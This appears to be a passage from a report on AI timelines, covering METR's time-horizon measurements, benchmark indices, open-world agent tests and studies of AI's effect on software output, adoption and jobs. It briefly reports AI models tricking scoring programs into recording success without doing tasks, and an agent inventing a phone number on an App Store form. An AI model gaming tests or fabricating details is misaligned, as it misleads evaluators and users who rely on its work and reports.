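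Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether AI is self-sufficient. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common and AI does most of the research, but people still do some tasks and no one knows how replaceable they are. Most of the important decisions would come before anyone could confirm self-sufficiency, so the milestone is more useful for getting people to state their disagreement than for warning them.

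### What the proposals measure and who can see it

| Proposal | What it measures | Who can observe it | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning beyond checkable answers; robustness (Newman) | Capability | Anyone who can use the models | None |
| Length of task completed (Field and colleagues) | Capability | METR and other testers | Yes, for a fixed set of tasks |
| 10,000 lines of correct code (Field and colleagues) | Capability | Anyone who can use the models | Partial: no test of correctness |
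| AI trains a small model almost unaided (Field and colleagues) | Research automation | The developer, unless it publishes | Partial: no limit on human help |
| Tenfold uplift (Field and colleagues) | Research automation | AI companies | Partial: no agreed way to measure it |
| Over 50% of AI research automated (Sarma and colleagues) | Research automation | AI companies | Partial: no rule for counting research |
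| Adoption beyond enthusiasts (Newman) | Economic effect | Employers and survey organisations | None |
| National productivity (Sarma and colleagues) | Economic effect | Anyone, from official statistics | No threshold |
| Self-sufficient population (Planned Obsolescence) | Capability and economic effect | Nobody directly | A definition but no feasible test |
| Capital spending (Newman; Sarma and colleagues) | Inputs | Anyone, from company accounts | None, but easy to write |

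The public can easily see what companies spend and, eventually, what happens to productivity. Research automation bears most directly on the short-timeline view, but it happens inside a few companies that choose what to disclose.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AGI as an event to watch for. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project. The explosion was unmistakable, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They think AGI would have neither a clear moment of arrival nor such immediate effects.

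They argue that no definition makes AGI observable in a useful way. OpenAI's definition, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, depends on the state of the world, so nobody could test a system against it in a laboratory. For example, AI can't outperform a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people, however capable it is. Other definitions refer to human-like understanding, which is hard to detect from outside, or to test scores, which developers can raise without making AI more useful. People could therefore identify a system as AGI only after seeing its effect on the economy.

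Even a correct announcement would have no clear consequences. It wouldn't help a business decide what to automate or a government decide which safeguards to require. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it also wouldn't mean people were about to lose control, because an AI's power depends on the access and autonomy people give it as well as its abilities. This argument is weaker if a sufficiently capable AI could obtain access that nobody meant to give it.

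Forecasters can avoid much of the objection by choosing narrower events. An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would change the pace of research at the company that built it, whether or not hospitals or law firms adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and that early warning of it is important, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since either could arrive long before the other. This is a good reason to replace AGI with SAR as a milestone rather than abandon milestones altogether.

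The narrower events with the largest consequences are also vague. For example, whether an Automated Coder exists depends on what a company would rather give up, a choice it may never have to make. Concrete substitutes are easier to check but may not matter. The forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said of danger thresholds that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

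Kokotajlo and a sceptic called Thane ran into this problem in the comments on Newman's post. Thane believed that language models match each problem to a stored template, whereas people can build a new understanding of it. He said he would change his mind if AI invented a new field of science. Kokotajlo wanted an earlier sign, because by the time that happened there probably wouldn't be much time left to act. He suggested that he, as a non-programmer, might describe an experiment to AI agents and have them carry it out as well as a professional would. Thane eventually proposed watching for AI that could solve ever harder research problems just by thinking for longer, with little or no extra supervision. But he wouldn't accept mathematics benchmarks as evidence, because a model might generate and check proofs until one worked. They ended up with what Thane called "something concrete-ish to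 watch out for", but they didn't make a bet.

Newman had already run into the same problem in Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *Toward Better AI Milestones*. He wanted milestones that were clearly defined, showed real impact on society, measured the ability of interest directly, and couldn't be met by a trick or a fluke. The bar exam doesn't meet these criteria because GPT-4 could pass it without the memory or reliability needed to practise law. Real work is a better test, but it changes as AI improves. For instance, many open-source projects publish lists of problems that anyone may fix. AI will fix the ones it can, so the remaining problems will always be those it can't, and its success rate on them will stay near zero however good it gets. Measuring the share of fixed problems that AI solved unaided would avoid this, but it would capture the combined effect of all available tools, and only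 after the fact.

Newman's candidates also included writing a good novel, making scientific discoveries and displacing Google's engineers. He thought only two candidates passed all his tests: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a randomly chosen house. Neither would reveal much about whether AI can choose the right experiment to run next.

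## Whether test scores and task length measure the disputed capability

METR's time horizon has probably influenced AI forecasts more than any other test. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart intensely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score. Sceptics doubt that success on METR's tasks is good evidence that an AI can do real work, let alone run a research programme.

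### From test results to a task length

In January 2026, METR introduced a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to do them as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people average about five years' relevant experience but start with little or no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, though someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

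An AI model then attempts each task six times. It usually works several times faster than a person, but its own speed doesn't affect the result. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task's length rises. One way to write the curve is:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as *t* grows. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p(t) is 80%.

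METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values imply that *b* is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model has a one-in-three chance of completing a 16-hour task and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, though the 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

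A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR once estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can't tell these groups apart still has to check all the work.

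### How quickly the horizon has grown

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's first major update since the spring. It adds tasks far longer than any in the January set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at 50% success.

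| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
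| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

How fast the horizon is growing depends on which models and tasks METR includes. In January it compared its original 170 tasks with the new set and found these doubling times:

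| Models released since | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the 196-day figure as about seven months. It didn't retest the oldest models on the new tasks, so both figures in that row use the same early data. Changing the tasks made growth among recent models look about 20% faster, though the models hadn't changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR believes the new tasks are better but acknowledges it had no strict rule for choosing them.

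Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results on his website, gives later doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. According to Faisal, the doubling time in the November update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Estimates for recent years therefore range from three months to a little over four (or five and a half on the original tasks). The seven-month figure covers a longer history that includes much slower progress before 2024.

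### How much depends on the doubling time

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will reach a 50% horizon of a working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, it needs:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

AI takes 15 months to get there (May 2027) if the doubling time is four months, and 27 months (May 2028) if it is seven.

GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on a guess by one of Field and colleagues' interviewees. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 1.7 doublings longer than that of Opus 4.6, which came out seven months earlier. That is one doubling every four months, though METR used different tasks for the two models. If horizons had doubled every seven months, AI would have reached 40 hours in February 2027. It seems to have done so about half a year earlier than the guess implied.

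The effect is larger for more distant milestones. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which leaves nine doublings. These take three years at four months each, until spring 2029, and a little over five years at seven months each, until summer 2031. (Kokotajlo's own date is earlier, partly because he allows for growth faster than exponential.)

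Differences over the doubling time therefore explain a little over two years of disagreement about when AI will automate coding, but not decades. For AI to reach a one-year horizon only in 2050, the horizon would have to double every 32 months, about five times METR's longest estimate of the doubling time. People with very long timelines must expect the trend to slow dramatically, or think that AI could have a one-year horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue the latter.

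### Where the measurement breaks down

METR can find a model's limit only by giving the model tasks it fails. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range covers 15 months of progress. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

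METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the tasks as "now nearly saturated", and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that models had outgrown the tasks only at the "arbitrary" standard of 50% success, with plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right that 50% is a low bar for most jobs. But METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the stricter standard mostly delays the forecast. For Claude Opus 4.5 the two horizons were 3.4 doublings apart, or about 14 months of progress. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but hasn't measured it.

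The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may have timed only a few people. It ignores people who tried the task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that counting the failed attempts would lengthen models' horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

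Exponential growth soon makes up for fixed errors like these. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months. An error in the growth rate would matter more, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. But METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test for. If so, its times for those tasks are shorter than a typical programmer's would be, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's chart shows.

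Cheating also became a problem, because an AI can sometimes trick the scoring program into recording a success without doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically and has several people review the suspicious ones, but it still has to decide whether to count runs with cheating as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. When only a few tasks are long enough to challenge a model, a handful of disputed runs can change its time horizon a lot.

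### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any single set of tasks. It combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. A simple average wouldn't work, because companies rarely test old models on new benchmarks, and old benchmarks can't distinguish between new models.

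Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this kind of method in detail for a separate index of mathematical ability. It comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *d*, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known answers. Two models that were never given the same test can then be compared through other models that were given both tests.

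The units of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI. A model with a higher score is probably better, but a gain of ten points may not make the same practical difference at every point on the scale. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore doesn't show that AI is becoming more useful at a steady rate.

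On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The choice of benchmarks can make a bigger difference than the gap between these two rates. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version it appeared to represent six months of progress in two months.

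Naam mentions a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, an increase of five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. Because the rule comes from the horizons of the same models, this rate was bound to be similar to METR's trend and doesn't independently support it.

### Whether progress has accelerated

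A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should eventually make these trends curve upwards. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, Epoch's mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

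Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Others bent once, accelerated gradually or rose towards infinity at a fixed date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and earlier models. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date and measured its errors over the next six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the test.

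Progress clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to earlier models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This suggests that progress accelerated once, around 2024, and then continued steadily at the new rate. A better training method would be expected to produce that pattern, even without a feedback loop. But several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate of growth or rule those curves out.

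The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit the data best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, which might explain the lack of acceleration. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

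The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct results. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have improved as quickly. Growth could also slow again once reinforcement learning uses a large share of companies' computing power, because the amount it uses could no longer increase so quickly.

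Todd reports that many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They think an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his article had come to doubt this, because a junior programmer who can complete projects of a few weeks can't automatically lead one that lasts years. This is a fair objection to the idea that long tasks need no new skills, though AI might learn those skills faster than a person would.

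### Milestones that AI reached within months

AI models have solved individual benchmarks so quickly that the benchmarks have had little time to inform the dispute. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors are far too few to explain the rise.

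This is strong evidence about mathematics but weak evidence about timelines, because both camps had already predicted that most benchmarks would saturate.

ARC-AGI-3 was a more deliberate attempt to test the missing capability. It consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

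The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's input and memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness, which is used to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a harness that includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The higher score is a reasonable measure of what users can get from the system if those features help with most kinds of work, but the lower one is a better guide if they mainly help with these environments. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the Foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. A forecast that AI would "solve ARC-AGI-3 by October 2026" could have resolved either way, depending on whether the forecaster had specified the harness.

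SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, shows that a milestone can also fail because the test is faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct solution every time could still lose up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which could raise their scores without improving their programming ability. Either flaw could change a score by more than the few points that people had used for years to compare models.

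### Whether the tasks resemble the work

Even a test without errors may have poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability people take it to measure. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. Among other things, he objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This could easily distort the horizons, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that it would affect their growth less.

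Witkin's other main complaint, that the tasks differ from real work, is more serious. Because software scores every task automatically, the tasks need little judgement about what would be a good result. None involves working or competing with others, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake severely. METR listed these differences itself, and has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also supports this complaint, reporting that in October 2026 the company's agents completed only 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

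The AI Futures Project accepts that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, but it has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". As Naam acknowledges, the group knew that horizons on real work might be much shorter than on METR's tasks. It can allow for this by requiring a longer horizon before it expects AI to automate coding. If real tasks are always ten times as hard as METR's, the horizon must double another 3.3 times, which takes 13 months at the current rate. A hundredfold gap adds only a little over two years.

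This reply works if the gap stays the same size, but no fixed adjustment will be enough if the gap keeps growing. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different absolute levels, which supports the AI Futures Project. But the tasks in those fields were also scored, and companies have an incentive to train their models on anything they can score automatically. The more closely a benchmark resembles the training, the more its scores will rise relative to performance on ordinary work, and Naam thinks this is already happening.

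METR has tried to measure the disputed ability more directly by comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is better value than people only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It tested six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and about 1.5% faster, respectively. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

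METR estimates that a 1.5% improvement would take a person about 24 hours, so Opus 4.8's result is roughly what one might expect from a model with a time horizon of about a day. The cost comparison also indicates that AI gains less from a larger budget than people do. This matters for research, where the valuable discoveries often follow many expensive failed attempts. However, easy improvements were scarce because the contest's participants had already made training more than 20 times faster, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

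The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, doesn't give a trend for either task, and one round of testing can't show one. It also reports that Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

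Designing a useful test is much closer than fixing software to what a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would have to do. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a SAR in 2027, so they should expect models to start producing useful designs within months. Narayanan and Kapoor have much less reason to expect this. However, the result depends on the opinions of a few METR employees, who would need to judge the designs without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

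## Whether higher capability becomes dependable work and economic change

Two people can accept the data on METR's chart and still disagree about what will follow. One may expect an AI that can do a week's programming to transform companies within a year or two, while the other expects companies to spend many years learning where it fails, checking its work and reorganising around it. Higher test scores can't settle this because neither person doubts the scores, so the evidence has to come from real tasks, finished products, company accounts and payrolls.

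### Testing AI on real tasks

In an open-world evaluation, an AI agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in the real world, and people judge the attempt mainly by reading the record of what the agent did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) described the method and launched the CRUX project. A typical task would take a person days or weeks. Evaluators run it only once or a few times, and they may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing.

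They argue that benchmarks can mislead in both directions. Scores can overstate ability when developers train models on similar tasks, or when solutions pass automatic tests but aren't good enough to use. Many of the solutions that pass on SWE-bench would be rejected by the people who maintain the software projects. Scores can also understate ability, since an agent may fail a task only because a website blocks users who can't prove they are human. Benchmarks also need hundreds of cheap tasks, which rules out the most demanding ones. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, and few evaluators could afford hundreds of tests like that.

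People can disagree about what a result means even when it is recorded in detail. Claude wrote a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", a beginner's first program, without extra set-up. The project was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for long periods on a well-defined task, but the compiler wasn't a good product. Claude also ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. Anthropic reported weekly profits from a later version, but Wall Street Journal journalists still tricked it into giving everything away.

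### An agent publishes an iPhone app

For the first CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than the programming. The bureaucracy includes security certificates, a published privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The agent combined Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The team told it that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They spent about eight hours on the set-up and held two rehearsals, which exposed bugs they could fix beforehand.

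The agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The experiment cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and its running costs fell from $35 an hour to $3.

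People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were necessary because of Apple's policies or a software crash, but the fifth was avoidable and happened because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it. The agent also made up a phone number for a form, a mistake that nobody noticed until it turned up in the logs. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store page includes a badly formatted screenshot. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing their results, because spammers might use agents to submit thousands of apps.

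The agent passed because the test of success was whether the app got published. But the phone number it invented may matter more to anyone deciding how closely to supervise an agent. It asked for help with the login details but made up a plausible phone number when it didn't know the real one, so its user would have to check everything, including the parts that looked finished.

### What one run can show

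A single success shows that an agent can do a task but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. To show with the same confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, evaluators would need 59 successes in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), which would cost $59,000 at $1,000 per run.

One run also can't rank two models, because luck may matter more than the difference between them. Repeating the test a year later wouldn't measure progress cleanly either, since the internet would contain more material for an agent to copy, including accounts of the original experiment.

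The result counts most against anyone who thought that agents couldn't cope with real institutions at all. It is weaker evidence on the missing-capability argument, which is mainly about reliability. Narayanan, one of the paper's authors, had asked for an agent that worked reliably, even at great expense. The app agent was expensive and it worked, but nobody knows whether it was reliable. A longer version of the paper, also by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, cites research by several of them which found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. If that continues, people will have to keep checking AI's work even as it takes on harder tasks. (In a later test, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the main weaknesses were creativity and judgement.)

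### From more code to more software

Software is the best place to see whether faster tasks lead to more output, because programmers adopted AI agents early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to check and merge. The average active developer produced 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

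AI may not have caused all of this increase, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the true gain remains quite uncertain.

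The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, the company was unusually well placed to benefit, with no budget limits on its AI tools. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only about 12% in those started before 2022, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Banks and governments that depend on old software would probably gain less than the headline figure.

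Checking the code became the bottleneck in the data reported by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covered at least 54,000 merged pull requests in every quarter. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on work with no trace of AI. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

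The company responded by automating much of its checking within months, which is some evidence against the diffusion argument. A hospital or court would find this much harder, but an AI company might do it just as quickly.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software, though. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to identify when each developer adopted AI tools, then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

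| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production function with this elasticity, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, output is:

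Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the work that AI speeds up and *H* is the human effort needed to finish the job. If both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Increasing *A* indefinitely raises it by only 26%, because *H* hasn't changed. The short-timeline view holds that AI will soon do the work in *H* too. AI that could decide what to build, check the result and release it would remove this 26% limit. The company in He and colleagues' study had already moved much of its review to AI.

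Some released software finds hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four, and a growing share of apps failed to reach even a modest audience. An agent that can publish a faulty breathing app for $25 would produce this pattern, but good apps may also take longer to find users than the study allowed.

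Older trends can also look like effects of AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created in 2014 had six releases in their first year. The figure had reached ten by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, and was about 13 for packages created after ChatGPT.

These studies mostly miss software that companies write for themselves, which app marketplaces don't record and which could account for much of the benefit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI agents.

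### Adoption, profits and jobs

In the McKinsey survey, the share of organisations with revenue above $1 billion that used agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of all respondents who attributed any profit to AI was 37%, about the same as the year before. That share wouldn't rise if companies that were already benefiting made larger gains. But the share reporting that AI had a significant effect and contributed at least 5% of profits was also flat, at about 6%. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. They may be overestimating the benefit, or their organisations may not yet have found a use for the time saved.

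The US Census Bureau's figures are more representative. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. It has changed the question twice, so the results form three separate series (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The percentages below come from the economist Nathan Goldschlag for the first series and from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* for the other two.

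| What businesses were asked about | First figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 4.6%, early 2024 | 10%, September 2025 |
| AI in any business function | 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI, in any business function | 24.2%, mid-October 2026 | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 |

Joining the first two series would produce a sudden jump in autumn 2025, mostly because the question became broader. The second change followed an executive order and seems to have made little difference so far.

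Measured adoption also varies widely depending on whom one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work that November. By October 2026, about 40% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI. A firm counts as an adopter even if only one employee uses a chatbot to write an advertisement.

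Businesses' own plans have predicted AI adoption well six months ahead. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to early May expected to use AI within six months. The share actually using AI rose from 20.6% in mid-June to 25.0% at the start of November, so the plans were accurate or slightly too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans from the start of 2025 had also matched adoption by that June. A sudden rise in planned use would therefore be a useful early sign that adoption was speeding up.

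People have been much worse at predicting job losses. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only about half that share reported in 2026 that it had. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has still risen to 39%. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of former participants in the bank's small-business programme. Of those using AI, 84% reported no effect on the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

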